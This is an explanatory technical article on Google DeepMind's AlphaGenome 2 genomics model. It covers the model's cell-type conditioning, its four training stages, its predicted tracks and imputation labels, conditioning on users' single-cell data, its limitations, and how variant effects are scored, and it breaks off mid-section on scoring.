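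For the output layers, a little algebra suggests why. Let **h** be the finished description of a position, **s** and **o** the scales and offsets for a condition, and **w** and *b* the weights and constant of an output. With FiLM just before the output, the prediction is

**w** · (**s** × **h** + **o**) + *b* = (**w** × **s**) · **h** + (**w** · **o** + *b*)

where × multiplies the lists number by number. The right-hand side is another weighted sum of **h**, with weights and a constant that depend on the condition. AlphaGenome 1 already gives each track its own weights and constant, so conditioning at this point adds nothing that the first model could not express.

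The decoder has several layers, so conditioning it can do more than reweight a sum. But if only the decoder is conditioned, the transformer has already combined information from distant DNA without regard to cell type. An enhancer can act on one gene in a blood progenitor and on a different gene, or none, in a T cell. Transformer blocks compare the channels at two positions to calculate how much one draws on the other, so scaling the channels can change which enhancer influences which promoter. This explanation is inferred from the design, because the experiment shows where conditioning helps but doesn't show how the network uses it.

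A similar inference applies to the encoder, which compresses the DNA before the transformer blocks receive it. Without a condition, the encoder has to preserve patterns that might matter in any cell type. When the condition specifies a macrophage, it can discard patterns that only neurons use and keep more of what matters in macrophages. The decoder receives copies of the uncompressed layers, but the transformer receives only the compressed version.

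Research on images gives only partial support for early conditioning. *Modulating early visual processing by language* (de Vries, Strub and colleagues, 2017) used a related method to let a question influence an image network with four stages. Accuracy was 56.1% with no stages conditioned, 57.7% with only the last stage conditioned and 58.6% with all four conditioned. Conditioning the earlier stages helped, but conditioning the last stage alone gave nearly two thirds of the gain. In experiments by Perez and colleagues, a single FiLM layer did almost as well as four.

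The contrast with AlphaGenome 2 may come from what the early layers have to detect. De Vries and colleagues started with a network already trained to recognise objects and kept its original weights fixed. Its early layers detect edges and textures, which are useful for almost any question about a photograph. In DNA, even a short pattern can matter in one cell type and not in another, because only one of them makes the protein that binds to it.

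Because AlphaGenome 2 uses early conditioning, it has to repeat the whole calculation for each condition. A model with conditioning only at the end could process the DNA once and reuse most of the work for every cell type. To predict a variant's effect, AlphaGenome 2 also has to process both the original and the altered sequence for each condition. The extra computation is a drawback for someone who has a disease variant and doesn't know which cells it acts in. Google DeepMind still recommends AlphaGenome 1 for scoring a variant across all tissues and cell types at once.

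### Other changes to the network

The output stage has changed as well. AlphaGenome 1 has separate weights for each combination of measurement and cell type. Gayoso and colleagues separated the two in AlphaGenome 2. In simplified form:

prediction for measurement *m* at position *i* in condition **c** = **w**ₘ · **h**ᵢ(**c**) + *b*ₘ

The weights **w**ₘ are now specific to a kind of measurement, such as a particular histone mark, and are the same for every condition. The description of the position, **h**ᵢ(**c**), differs between cells. The model can therefore predict a measurement in a cell type where no laboratory has made it, if it was trained on that measurement in other cell types and on other measurements in that cell type.

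AlphaGenome 2 also replaces batch normalisation with two other methods. Batch normalisation adjusts each channel using averages over a group of training examples, and after training it uses stored averages. RMS normalisation uses only the example at hand, dividing its values by their root mean square:

normalised *x* = *x* / √(mean of *x*²)

The other method, layer normalisation, first subtracts the mean. The change makes sense for a conditional model, although this is again an inference. FiLM makes the channels behave differently in different cells, and one set of stored averages would have to work for both macrophages and neurons.

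AlphaGenome 2 also changes the side branch that predicts how often two regions of DNA touch. To describe each pair of regions, this branch needs the distance between them. AlphaGenome 1 learned a separate encoding of relative position, and AlphaGenome 2 uses rotary position embedding (RoPE) instead. RoPE treats the numbers at each position as pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position. When the network compares positions *m* and *n*, the rotations partly cancel and leave an angle proportional to *m* − *n*, so the comparison depends on how far apart the regions are, not where they lie in the sequence.

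### What the model predicts

Google DeepMind's *Model output metadata* lists 15 types of output. Thirteen correspond to laboratory measurements in the training data, with these numbers for human cells:

| Measurement | Conditions with data | Tracks | Letters per output value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA along genes (bulk RNA-seq) | 306 | 738 | 1 |
| Start of transcription (CAGE) | 268 | 550 | 1 |
| Gene activity (single-cell RNA-seq) | 1,943 | 5,028 | one value per gene |
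| Accessibility (DNase-seq) | 330 | 385 | 1 |
| Accessibility (bulk ATAC-seq) | 178 | 179 | 1 |
| Accessibility (single-cell ATAC-seq) | 704 | 731 | 1 |
| Histone marks | 221 | 1,183 | 128 |
| Transcription factor binding | 181 | 1,709 | 128 |
| CpG methylation | 185 | 190 | 1 |
| Splice sites | 227 | 1,135 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | 227 | 560 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | 227 | 280 | 1 |
| Contacts between regions | 73 | 73 | 2,048 |

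The remaining two types are available only when users supply their own single-cell data. One is a cleaned-up estimate of each gene's activity, and the other is the embedding that the cell encoder produced.

Single-cell gene activity has by far the widest coverage, but its 5,028 tracks represent fewer than 5,028 kinds of cell because the model has separate tracks for different sequencing methods, for whole cells and isolated nuclei, and for the two strands of DNA. Separate tracks probably help the model distinguish technical differences from biological ones, because the output weights can account for the effects of a sequencing method while the embedding describes the cell. The single-cell RNA output also gives only one total for each gene, so a user who wants to see how RNA changes along a gene needs the bulk output, which covers only 306 conditions.

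CpG methylation is a new output in AlphaGenome 2. For each C directly followed by a G, the model predicts the fraction of DNA copies in the sample that carry a methyl mark on that C. It makes separate predictions for bulk and single-cell measurements. Since a gene with a methylated promoter is usually silent, this output can help explain why the model predicts little RNA from a gene in a particular cell type.

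AlphaGenome 2 predicts splice sites separately for each condition. AlphaGenome 1 had four splice-site tracks, which were the same for every cell type. Only its predictions of splice site usage and splice junctions differed between cell types.

AlphaGenome 2 no longer predicts PRO-cap, which covered only six samples in AlphaGenome 1. CAGE also measures where transcription starts, but PRO-cap captures RNA that the cell is still making, including short-lived RNA from enhancers that CAGE often misses. Anyone who needs PRO-cap predictions has to use AlphaGenome 1.

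## What it was trained on and in what order

Gayoso and colleagues trained AlphaGenome 2 in four stages, using the same kinds of bulk measurement as for the first model and a large collection of single-cell data. Totals of the single-cell data over all cells of one type, called pseudobulks, helped the network learn how different cells use DNA. In the last stage, the model was trained on profiles of individual cells to infer a condition from a cell's gene activity.

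### Bulk tracks, pseudobulks and single cells

The bulk data grew only modestly from AlphaGenome 1. Google DeepMind lists about 10% more human tracks of RNA along genes. Maps of contacts between DNA regions grew most, from 12 human samples to 73.

The larger addition is 3,977 pseudobulk tracks of gene activity and accessibility. They come from 36 human and mouse studies, many of which measured both activity and accessibility. The human gene-activity data cover 1,943 conditions, more than six times as many as bulk RNA-seq. The documentation gives higher track counts because it lists the two strands of DNA separately for gene activity. Counting each pair of strands once gives 2,514 human tracks of gene activity and 731 of accessibility, which would leave about 730 for mouse.

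DNA methylation is also a new data type, with 190 tracks covering 185 human conditions. Some tracks come from bulk samples and others from single cells. At most five conditions have both, so the model has little data for learning how the two methods differ in the same cells.

The final stage draws its cells from the last part of the collection, 107 million human single-cell RNA profiles. These come from CELLxGENE, a public repository, and from the human studies behind the pseudobulks. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reports in *谷歌DeepMind发布AlphaGenome 2* (2026) that the cells come from 68 tissues. It describes them as human and mouse, but Gayoso and colleagues count only human profiles in the 107 million.

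Google DeepMind again took the DNA sequence from one reference genome per species instead of from the donors. If a donor's variant had closed an enhancer, the network would learn from a closed enhancer paired with the sequence of an open one. Adding up cells from many donors dilutes such errors, but it also removes most of the information that the donors' differences could have provided about variants.

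### Grouping measurements by condition

Laboratories rarely measure everything in the same sample. One may publish RNA data from B cells and another chromatin accessibility data, using different names for the cell type. DeepMind matched each dataset to a term in a standard ontology, so both of these would be labeled B cell (CL:0000236) and share an embedding.

Sharing an embedding matters because most of the possible measurements have never been made. The model has 911 outputs for transcription factor binding (counting technical variants of the same experiment separately), and 181 human conditions have at least one such measurement. Filling every combination would take about 165,000 tracks, but laboratories have produced only 1,709, or roughly 1%. When a condition has little binding data, its other measurements still help determine its embedding.

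For the single-cell studies, DeepMind kept the cell-type labels from each study and matched them to ontology terms. The quality of a pseudobulk therefore depends partly on how well the original researchers labeled their cells. If 5% of the cells in a T-cell group were really monocytes, a gene with an activity of 1,000 in monocytes and 0 in T cells would appear to have an activity of 50 in T cells. The network would then be trained to predict this false T-cell activity from the DNA sequence.

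Coarse labels cause a different problem, a smaller version of the dilution in bulk tissue. One study may label all its T cells "T cell" while another divides them into a dozen types. If activated cells make up a fifth of the first study's T cells, an enhancer that is open only in activated cells will have a fifth of the signal in the pseudobulk that it has in them. The model would then learn that the enhancer is weakly open in T cells in general, and would underestimate the effect in activated cells of a variant that breaks it.

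Inconsistent labels can split one cell type into two conditions or merge two types into one. Splitting leaves less data for each embedding, and if one condition gets all the RNA data and the other all the accessibility data, the model loses the connection between them. Merging may be worse. For example, one term can cover both resting cells from a laboratory that measured RNA and activated cells from another that measured accessibility. No cell has both profiles, so the embedding has to be a compromise between the two states.

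An ontology records that some terms are more specific than others. The data catalogue of IGVF, a research consortium that studies how genomic variation affects function, represents ontologies as graphs that link parent terms to child terms. A lookup table of embeddings does not contain these links. Google DeepMind's *Navigating data ontologies* lists "T-cell" and "CD4-positive, alpha-beta T cell" as separate entries in the first model's catalogue. A conditional model with an embedding for each would have to learn from the measurements that the second is a kind of the first.

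Two related tracks in the same catalogue can differ widely. In bulk ATAC-seq, the average non-zero value is 0.74 for the T-cell track and 4.37 for the CD4-positive track. CD4-positive cells usually make up most of the T cells in blood, so a sixfold biological difference is unlikely, and sequencing depth is a more likely cause. An embedding trained on such data can reflect properties of the experiment as well as the cell. AlphaGenome 2 has separate outputs for different sequencing methods, which should reduce the problem, but they cannot correct for every difference between laboratories that use the same method.

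Composite conditions, such as UBERON:0000178_CL:0000907 for a kind of memory T cell in blood, can distinguish cells of the same type from different organs. Temporary states are harder to label. Gayoso and colleagues describe the reference conditions as tissues, cell lines and cell types, and a T cell is still the same type of cell 16 hours after stimulation. The single-cell encoder offers a way around this limit because it starts from the cell's gene activity and needs no label.

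### The four stages

AlphaGenome 1 went through two stages of training, pre-training and distillation, according to Google DeepMind's *Access AlphaGenome on Hugging Face*. AlphaGenome 2 adds one stage between them and another at the end:

| Stage | What training changes | What stays frozen | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Eight complete networks | Nothing | Measured tracks |
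| Condition refinement | Condition embeddings and FiLM layers in all eight | The rest of each network | Measured tracks |
| Distillation | One new network, the student | The eight teachers | The teachers' average predictions for mutated DNA |
| Post-training | The link between single-cell profiles and the student | The student | Individual human cells |

In pre-training, DeepMind started eight networks of the same design from different random weights and trained each on the reference conditions. Each training example pairs a stretch of DNA with a condition. Training updates the convolutions, transformer, embeddings and FiLM layers together. The FiLM layers let the condition adjust the network's channels.

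In the next stage, **condition refinement**, DeepMind froze most of each network and continued to train only the embeddings and the FiLM layers. A likely reason is that the parts of the network learn at different rates. Every example helps to train the convolutions, but an embedding improves only on examples from its own condition, and there are at least 1,943 human conditions. Each embedding also has to keep adapting as the rest of the network changes. Freezing the rest lets the embeddings settle and preserves the shared knowledge of DNA patterns.

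This stage still adjusts many weights. The 1,943 embeddings have 256 numbers each, or about half a million in total. AlphaGenome 2 also has a FiLM layer in every block, and one such layer for 1,536 channels, the width of the first model's transformer, would have about 790,000 weights. All conditions share these layers, so refining them for one cell type can also change the predictions for others.

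**Distillation.** A single student network learned to reproduce the average prediction of the eight refined networks, its teachers, for DNA with random mutations. The student has the same architecture as its teachers, and it processes the DNA when researchers use AlphaGenome 2.

The first model had 64 teachers. How much is lost by using eight depends on how similar the teachers' mistakes are. If each teacher's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two teachers have correlation ρ, then the average of *n* teachers has an error variance of

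σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the teachers' errors were independent (ρ = 0), eight teachers would leave 12.5% of the variance and 64 would leave 1.6%. But the teachers share their data and design, so their errors are probably correlated. If ρ were 0.5, a value invented for illustration, eight teachers would leave 56% and 64 would leave 51%, so using eight times as many would help little. Compute may also have been a consideration, since each conditional teacher needs a separate run for every condition.

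The last stage, post-training, uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. The input is the gene activity of a human cell, and the list has 256 numbers. A cell has thousands of active genes, so the autoencoder can't store each one's activity separately and has to learn which genes tend to rise and fall together.

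The student can't use these numbers directly, because its own embeddings developed separately and their 256 positions have different meanings. Gayoso and colleagues built a small two-layer network, called an adapter, to convert the numbers into the student's kind of embedding. DeepMind kept the student frozen during this alignment, which presumably compares the gene activity the student predicts from DNA with the activity measured in the cell and adjusts the adapter to bring the two closer.

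Freezing the student prevents noisy single-cell profiles from damaging what it has learned about DNA. It also prevents the 107 million cells from teaching the student to recognise a binding pattern that it missed in the earlier stages. Only the bulk tracks and pseudobulks could do that. The cells can still help the model find a suitable embedding for an unfamiliar cell. The post-training cells are all human, and Google DeepMind offers this way of defining a condition only for human data.

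### Why mutated sequences should help with variants

In pre-training, the network learns to predict what happens at each place in the reference genome. But to score a variant, it has to compare two sequences that differ by perhaps one letter in a million, and at least one of them usually doesn't occur in the reference. A network can predict the reference well and still get the effect of the change wrong.

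A network might memorise its training data. It could recognise a region from the letters around an enhancer and reproduce the tracks from training, without using the binding site that makes the enhancer work. Its prediction for the reference sequence would then be accurate, but it wouldn't change if a variant broke the site. In training the first model, DeepMind also shifted the DNA at random by up to 2,048 letters. This discourages the network from relying on exact positions in the input, but it can still recognise the region because every letter keeps the same neighbours.

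Random mutations make it harder for the student to rely on memorised tracks. It has to match the teachers' prediction for each altered version of a region, so a memorised track is wrong when that prediction changes with the sequence. This also trains the student to predict variant effects, because correct predictions for two slightly different sequences give the correct difference between them.

Averaging helps with the difference too. Let *f*ₜ be the prediction of teacher *t*, *x* the reference sequence and *x′* the mutated one. The teacher's estimate of the mutation's effect is

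*f*ₜ(*x′*) − *f*ₜ(*x*)

Both terms contain errors. Laboratory data limited the error at *x* during pre-training, but nothing limited it at *x′*, where each teacher extrapolates differently. The student learns the average of eight teachers, which cancels part of their disagreement. In a conditional model, the same applies to contrasts between cells. If one teacher predicts a larger effect in CD4 than in CD8 T cells and the others don't, averaging removes most of that contrast.

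The teachers have no measurements for the mutated DNA, however, so distillation cannot correct a mistake they all share. It can also blur an effect when they disagree. For example, an enhancer might have two binding sites, A and B, that nearly always occur together in the genome. A network trained only on the reference genome has little basis for deciding which one matters. If five teachers attribute all the activity to A and three attribute it to B, their average prediction is that breaking A removes 5/8 of the activity and breaking B removes 3/8. If only A matters in the cell, the student predicts an effect for A that is in the right direction but too small, and an effect for B that does not exist.

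### Separating the data from the conditioning

AlphaGenome 2 was trained on more data and has a different architecture, but two experiments give some idea of what the architecture contributes. One compared networks that received the condition in different places, and found that conditioning the encoder and transformer gave most of the gain. If these networks were trained on the same data, as is normal in such a comparison, the gain came from the conditioning.

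In the other experiment, Gayoso and colleagues fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 on single-cell data and tested it on eQTLs in immune cells from TenK10K. At 90% precision (nine in ten of the variants picked were causal), it found 16% of the causal variants and AlphaGenome 2 found 30%. Fine-tuning the old architecture on single-cell data was therefore not enough to match the new model. But the 14-point difference also includes the effects of the new output stage, the new normalisation and the extra stages of training. AlphaGenome 1 was at a further disadvantage because its layers had already been trained on bulk data before the fine-tuning.

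Neither experiment measures how much the single-cell data contributed. Measuring that would require training AlphaGenome 2 on bulk data alone, with early conditioning, and testing it on the same eQTLs. The benefits of early conditioning and single-cell data probably depend on each other. Early conditioning lets the network treat related cells differently, but bulk tissues and cell lines provide few closely related cells to learn the differences from. Pseudobulks provide many, but a network whose layers are the same for every cell type has trouble using them. This would explain why earlier models with only one of the two changes had not clearly outperformed Borzoi or AlphaGenome 1.

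## Predicting for new cell states and unmade measurements

The catalogue of reference conditions lacks some cell states and has little besides gene activity data for many of the cells it includes. AlphaGenome 2 can make predictions for a new condition that users define from their own cells. It can also predict a measurement that nobody has made in a given condition. Researchers will often need both kinds of prediction at once, but the two work differently and can fail for different reasons.

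### From a user's cells to a condition

To define a new condition, a user gives the software single-cell RNA data from up to 256 human cells, plus a name for the condition. The cell encoder compresses each cell's gene activity into 256 numbers. The adapter, the small network added in post-training, converts the result into the same kind of embedding that the model uses for reference conditions. From then on the model works as it would for an entry in the catalogue:

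**c** = adapter(encoder(**y**)) + **s**

prediction = *F*(**x**, **c**)

Here **y** is the gene activity of the user's cells, **s** is the species embedding for humans, **x** is the DNA sequence and *F* is the sequence model. The weights stay the same for every user's cells. The formula doesn't show how the model combines cells. It must do so at some point, because Google DeepMind lists the encoder's output as one embedding per cell, while each prediction is for a single cell state.

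A few dozen cells are enough, according to *Google AlphaGenome 2 lit l'ADN cellule par cellule, avec une vraie finesse* (Montor, 2026). This is plausible even though single-cell data are noisy, because a change of state usually affects many genes together. Suppose the sequencing method catches an average of 0.1 RNA copies of a certain gene per cell. Thirty cells then yield about three copies, with a random error of √3/3, or 58%, so a researcher could hardly tell whether the gene's activity had doubled. If 100 such genes rise together, thirty cells yield about 300 copies in total, and the error falls to √300/300, or 6%. An encoder that has learned which genes rise together can therefore recognise a state even when the measurement of each gene is very noisy.

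Unlike in an eQTL study, the cells can also come from very few people, because they serve only to describe the cell state and the user supplies the variant separately. One patient's sample could be enough, but it will also reflect that patient's age, treatment and other illnesses, and a researcher with only one patient can't separate the effects of these from the cell state.

*AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点* (文婷, 2026) reports that Sarah Teichmann, a professor of medicine at Cambridge, is most excited by AlphaGenome 2's ability to adapt to new single-cell data with few cells and no retraining. Teichmann co-founded the Human Cell Atlas, which supplied some of the training data.

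Expression conditioning still requires cells from the state of interest. Лищук (2026), in *Google DeepMind представила модель для предсказания эффектов вариантов генов AlphaGenome 2*, writes that the model can use gene activity in one state to forecast other states, but the documentation describes only a prediction for the state of the cells that the user supplies. A laboratory with only resting T cells can't predict with this method what a variant would do after activation, unless it uses activated cells from another study.

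Google DeepMind advises users to start with a reference condition and says that the catalogue covers most needs. One likely reason for this advice is that training fitted each reference embedding to all the measurements available for that condition, which may include accessibility or histone marks, whereas the cell encoder has to infer an embedding from RNA alone.

### T cells after an mRNA vaccine

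Google DeepMind demonstrated expression conditioning on single-cell data from a study of an mRNA COVID-19 vaccine, a dataset AlphaGenome 2 had not trained on. According to Лищук, the model distinguished T cells that the vaccine had activated from resting ones. It also predicted that a variant linked to severe COVID-19 disrupts gene activity more strongly in the activated cells.

A comparison like this one takes two conditions and two sequences. The activated cells go through the encoder and adapter to give one condition vector, and the resting cells go through to give another. For each condition, the model then makes a prediction for the reference sequence and one for the sequence with the variant. The quantity of interest is a difference between differences:

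[*F*(variant, activated) − *F*(reference, activated)] − [*F*(variant, resting) − *F*(reference, resting)]

Both brackets use the same DNA and the same network weights, so any difference between them must come from the gene activity of the two groups of cells.

Suppose the variant lowers a gene's predicted activity from 10 to 9 in resting cells, a 10% loss, and from 60 to 42 in activated cells, a 30% loss. The effect is then larger in activated cells in both absolute and relative terms. If activity in activated cells fell only from 60 to 54, the loss would be 10% in both states. The absolute change would still be six times as large in activated cells, but only because they use the gene more. Only the first pattern suggests that the variant affects a regulatory element that matters more after activation.

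Distinguishing the two kinds of T cell is the easier part of the demonstration, because activation changes the activity of many genes and standard methods for sorting single cells can usually detect it without a DNA model. Separating them does show that compression into 256 numbers preserves the distinction, which is necessary for everything that follows.

The prediction about the variant is more useful and harder to check. The variant's link with severe COVID-19 can't confirm it, because that link doesn't reveal the cell type. An eQTL study of T cells from vaccinated donors would be better evidence, as would an experiment that edits the variant into T cells and measures the gene's expression before and after activation. Until someone does one of these, the prediction is a plausible hypothesis about which cells the variant acts in.

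It is also unclear how new the cell state was. Montor's example of a state absent from training is immune cells responding to a vaccine. The dataset was new to the model, but the 107 million cells used in post-training very probably include activated T cells from other studies, since these are common in blood and inflamed tissue. If so, the demonstration shows that the model can handle a new laboratory's data and a new trigger for a familiar response. A state unlike any in the training data would be a harder test.

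### Comparison with models trained on the same cohort

Before AlphaGenome 2, a group with a new single-cell cohort would usually have trained a specialised model on it. Gayoso and colleagues found that AlphaGenome 2 outperformed specialised models trained directly on the target cohorts. AlphaGenome 2 was given only the cells' gene activity and was not fine-tuned.

A new cohort adds little information about DNA, although a specialised model can adjust its weights to fit the cohort. If a model pairs every cell with the same reference genome, a million more cells give it better measurements of the same enhancers but no new sequences. AlphaGenome 2 has already learned from those enhancers in hundreds of other cell types and was also trained on mutated DNA during distillation. For predicting variant effects, this broader training can help more than a close fit to one dataset.

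Gayoso and colleagues also argue that predictions for cell types in the training data had to improve first. Earlier conditional models could accept unseen samples, but they distinguished poorly even between the cell types they were trained on, which limited their use on new ones. If a network's predictions for B cells and T cells are almost the same, giving it an accurate embedding for a new kind of T cell will change its predictions little.

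The comparison doesn't show how much the user's own cells contribute. AlphaGenome 2 might outperform a specialised model on a cohort of blood cells even if the user ignored the cohort and picked the nearest reference condition. Running the same cohort with the encoder and then with the nearest reference condition would measure the encoder's benefit. A third run, with an embedding trained directly on the cohort while the rest of the network stayed frozen, would measure what users lose by skipping training. The encoder should help more with a rare or temporary state than with a common type such as a monocyte, for which the nearest reference condition may already be very good.

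### Predicting a measurement that nobody made

By Google DeepMind's counts, at least 1,239 of the 1,943 human conditions with single-cell gene activity data have no single-cell accessibility data. For these cells, a researcher may know that a gene is active but not which parts of the DNA around it are open. AlphaGenome 2 can predict the missing accessibility data, which is called imputation.

This is possible because AlphaGenome 2 keeps its output weights separate from its condition embeddings. For 100 measurements and 1,000 conditions, the first model would need 100,000 sets of output weights, one for each pairing. AlphaGenome 2 needs only 100 sets of weights and 1,000 embeddings, and any set can be combined with any embedding.

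The quality of the prediction depends on what the network learned from conditions with both kinds of data. Suppose laboratories have measured RNA and accessibility in macrophages and neurons, but only RNA in a certain lung cell. The network learns from macrophages and neurons how a gene's activity relates to the enhancers around it, and applies this relationship to the lung cell. The lung cell's RNA shapes its embedding, and the embedding changes how the network processes the DNA. If the network predicts that RNA best when the embedding makes it treat a certain transcription factor's binding sites as important, the embedding will also affect the predicted accessibility at those sites.

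The same method works for cells that a user supplies. Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) describes the model compressing data from a small single-cell experiment, then predicting accessibility or DNA methylation for that cell state. According to the article, these predictions can help scientists choose their next experiment. For example, a group with RNA from a few dozen rare cells might use predicted accessibility to pick three enhancers to test, instead of using up the remaining cells on a broad survey.

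Imputed tracks do not provide independent evidence, however. If a variant lowers both the predicted accessibility of an enhancer and the predicted activity of a nearby gene, one mistake can produce both results, because they come from the same DNA, the same condition vector and mostly the same layers. Two laboratory measurements that agreed would be much stronger evidence.

### Observed, supported and exploratory tracks

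The software attaches a label to every predicted track to show whether the training data included that measurement in that condition. Google DeepMind defines three labels:

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| observed | The training data included this measurement in this condition | RNA along genes in neural stem cells |
| imputed_supported | The measurement is missing, but the model can impute it from another kind of data measured in the condition | Accessibility in a cell type with only gene-activity data |
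| imputed_exploratory | Nobody has benchmarked this kind of prediction, so users should treat it as a hypothesis | Binding of a rarely studied transcription factor in a cell type with only gene-activity data |

The first example is a track in the training data. The other two illustrate the definitions. Users should check the label the software gives to the track they are interested in.

A track labeled "observed" is still the software's prediction, not the laboratory's data. Whatever the label, there is usually no measurement of the altered sequence to check a variant's prediction against. By the same definitions, no track can count as observed in a condition a user has just defined from new cells.

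The catalogue's summary table can also mislead, because it gives each type of output in each condition only the best label that any of its tracks has. If a laboratory has measured only one of the 911 transcription factor binding tracks in a cell type, the table lists binding there as observed, even though the other 910 tracks are imputed. The labels on the individual tracks show which are observed and which are imputed.

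Some imputation is much less ambitious than predicting accessibility from RNA. Single-cell accessibility has five tracks per condition, one for each sequencing protocol, and most laboratories use only one protocol for a given cell type. The 704 human conditions with such data could have 3,520 tracks, but only 731 have been measured. To fill in the other 79%, the model only has to predict what a different protocol would have measured in cells whose accessibility is already known.

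Transcription factor binding is at the other extreme, with 772 factors and an average of only about two observed human tracks per factor. Suppose a factor has been measured only in liver cells. The model can learn which sites the factor binds there, but it has no example of how binding changes in a cell that lacks the factor or keeps those sites closed. In a neuron, it might wrongly predict binding wherever the DNA pattern occurs in open chromatin. Data on other factors can help, because the network learns from them that cells differ in which patterns they use, but nothing in the training data directly corrects a mistake about this factor.

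A fair test of imputation would hide the accessibility data for one cell type, predict them from the remaining data, and compare the prediction with the hidden data. It should also check whether the prediction is more accurate than the average accessibility over all other cell types. Many promoters are open in almost every cell type, so the average alone can match a new cell type quite well. An imputed track is useful where it correctly predicts how the cell type differs from that average.

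### Unfamiliar cells

Google DeepMind warns that expression conditioning may fail to capture the variation in cells that differ substantially from the training data. The design suggests two ways this could happen. First, the encoder may ignore unusual gene expression, because it learned to summarise the variation in its training cells using only 256 numbers. If an experimental drug switched on an unusual set of genes in T cells, the encoder might still produce the embedding of an ordinary T cell. The predictions would then look sensible, and might even be accurate for ordinary T cells, but they would leave out the drug's effect.

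The encoder may instead capture the difference and produce an embedding unlike any that the sequence model received in training. The FiLM layers limit the scales but not the offsets, so an unusual embedding could shift some channels to values that later layers never received in training. This might produce strange tracks, which would be easier to recognize as errors than plausible tracks for the wrong state.

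Even a perfect embedding of a new cell state adds nothing to what the model learned about DNA in training. If the state combines familiar transcription factors in a new way, the model has some chance of handling it. But if the state depends on a factor that was inactive in every training condition, training gave the sequence model no signal for learning that factor's binding pattern, and data from the user's cells can't supply it through the embedding.

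Users can check for some of these problems. The software can return the embedding of each cell, so a researcher can see whether treated and untreated cells form separate groups. It can also return the model's estimate of each gene's activity, which the researcher can compare with the RNA measured in the same cells. If the drug raised the activity of 50 genes and the model predicts ordinary levels for all of them, there is little reason to trust its variant predictions for that state. A match is weaker evidence that the variant predictions are right, since a model can predict a gene's activity correctly while relying on the wrong enhancer.

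It is harder to tell in advance whether a sample is far from the training data. Newzroom dot Africa points out that Google DeepMind has not said how many of the training profiles came from people of African ancestry. A laboratory studying donors of African ancestry therefore can't tell from the published totals how well the data represent them.

### Mixed and mislabelled samples

Single-cell data are never perfectly sorted. A group labeled as T cells may contain a few monocytes, or a group of activated cells may include many that are still at rest. Mixing two states in one condition can affect the prediction in ways other than diluting the signal, depending on how the model combines the cells.

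The invented channel from the discussion of FiLM needs two neighbouring binding sites and an activated T cell. With both sites present, its output was 0.6 in activated cells (offset −1.2) and zero in resting cells (offset −2.0). If a quarter of the sample is activated, the true average is a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15. But if the model blends the cells first and the offset ends up a quarter of the way from the resting value to the activated one, at −1.8, it cancels the 1.8 that the two sites contribute, and the output is zero. A variant that destroyed one of the sites would have no predicted effect through this channel, although it matters in a quarter of the cells.

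The remedy is to inspect each cell's embedding and split the sample before making predictions. Including doubtful cells has little benefit, because each call accepts at most 256 cells and a few dozen already give good results.

If a researcher supplies monocytes but calls them T cells, the model should still predict for monocytes, because the encoder works from gene activity. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the result to T cells. A mislabelled reference condition is worse because the wrong data helped train its embedding. Supplying fresh, carefully sorted cells can avoid that problem, and can also help when a reference condition combines states that the researcher needs to separate.

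### Different chromatin, similar gene activity

Two groups of cells can have nearly the same RNA but differ in which DNA is open. After an infection, for example, some T cells return to rest as memory cells. They stop making RNA from many genes used during the infection, but some of the enhancers stay open, which helps the cells respond faster the next time. Some genes differ in activity between memory cells and T cells that have never encountered an infection, so the encoder has some information for telling them apart. In other cases, the difference in RNA may be too small to detect.

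Expression conditioning cannot recover such a difference. If states A and B have the same gene activity, then **y**_A = **y**_B, so **c**_A = **c**_B, and for any DNA sequence

*F*(**x**, **c**_A) = *F*(**x**, **c**_B)

The same holds for every type of output, including accessibility and methylation. A better sequence model would not help, because the information is missing from the input. In practice the two profiles will differ slightly because of noise, and the model may then predict a small, meaningless difference between the states.

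This matters for disease because a variant in an open but inactive enhancer may have no effect on RNA until the cell is stimulated again. A researcher who profiles only the resting cells could conclude that the variant does nothing. Profiling the cells after stimulation would capture a change that the encoder can use, but the laboratory has to measure accessibility to find out which enhancers are open before stimulation. Expression conditioning can't take that measurement as input, but a reference condition can reflect it. A reference condition with observed accessibility is therefore a better choice than a newly defined one for studying enhancers that open before their genes become active, provided that the catalogue contains the right cells.

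## How the effect of a variant is scored

To see what one variant near one gene does in monocytes, a researcher could plot the predicted tracks for both versions of the DNA and compare them by eye. This doesn't work for thousands of variants, so AlphaGenome 2's software includes variant scorers, which reduce each pair of tracks to a single number, the effect score. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* lists 23 ready-made scorers, all of which follow the same procedure.

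### From two predictions to one number

The model first makes a prediction for the reference sequence and then for the altered one, using the same condition both times. Google DeepMind recommends giving it the full million letters. The variant's position has to refer to hg38, a version of the human reference genome. The software doesn't require the reference letter a user enters to match the genome, so a position copied from a paper that used an older version can produce a normal-looking score for the wrong place.

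If the variant swaps one letter for another, the two predictions line up position by position. An insertion or deletion shifts everything after it, so the software aligns the altered prediction with the reference and assigns deleted letters a signal of zero. Suppose four neighbouring letters have signals of 2, 5, 4 and 1, and a variant deletes the middle two. The aligned signals are then 2, 0, 0 and 1. The total falls from 12 to 3 even though the remaining letters are as accessible as before, so a deletion inside open DNA tends to get a negative score just for removing open DNA. For an insertion, the software keeps only the highest signal among the inserted letters.

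The scorer then discards most of the prediction. For bulk accessibility, it keeps the 501 letters centered on the variant. For RNA, it keeps the gene's exons, the parts that can remain in the RNA after splicing, even if they are hundreds of thousands of letters from the variant.

Finally, the scorer aggregates what is left and subtracts. For accessibility, the formula is

score = log₂(sum of altered + 1) − log₂(sum of reference + 1)

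If the signal in the window rises from 100 to 150, the score is log₂(151) − log₂(101), or about 0.58. A fall from 150 to 100 gives −0.58, and doubling a strong signal gives about 1. Adding 1 to each value avoids taking the logarithm of zero and keeps scores small where the signal is weak, so a doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 scores only 0.13.

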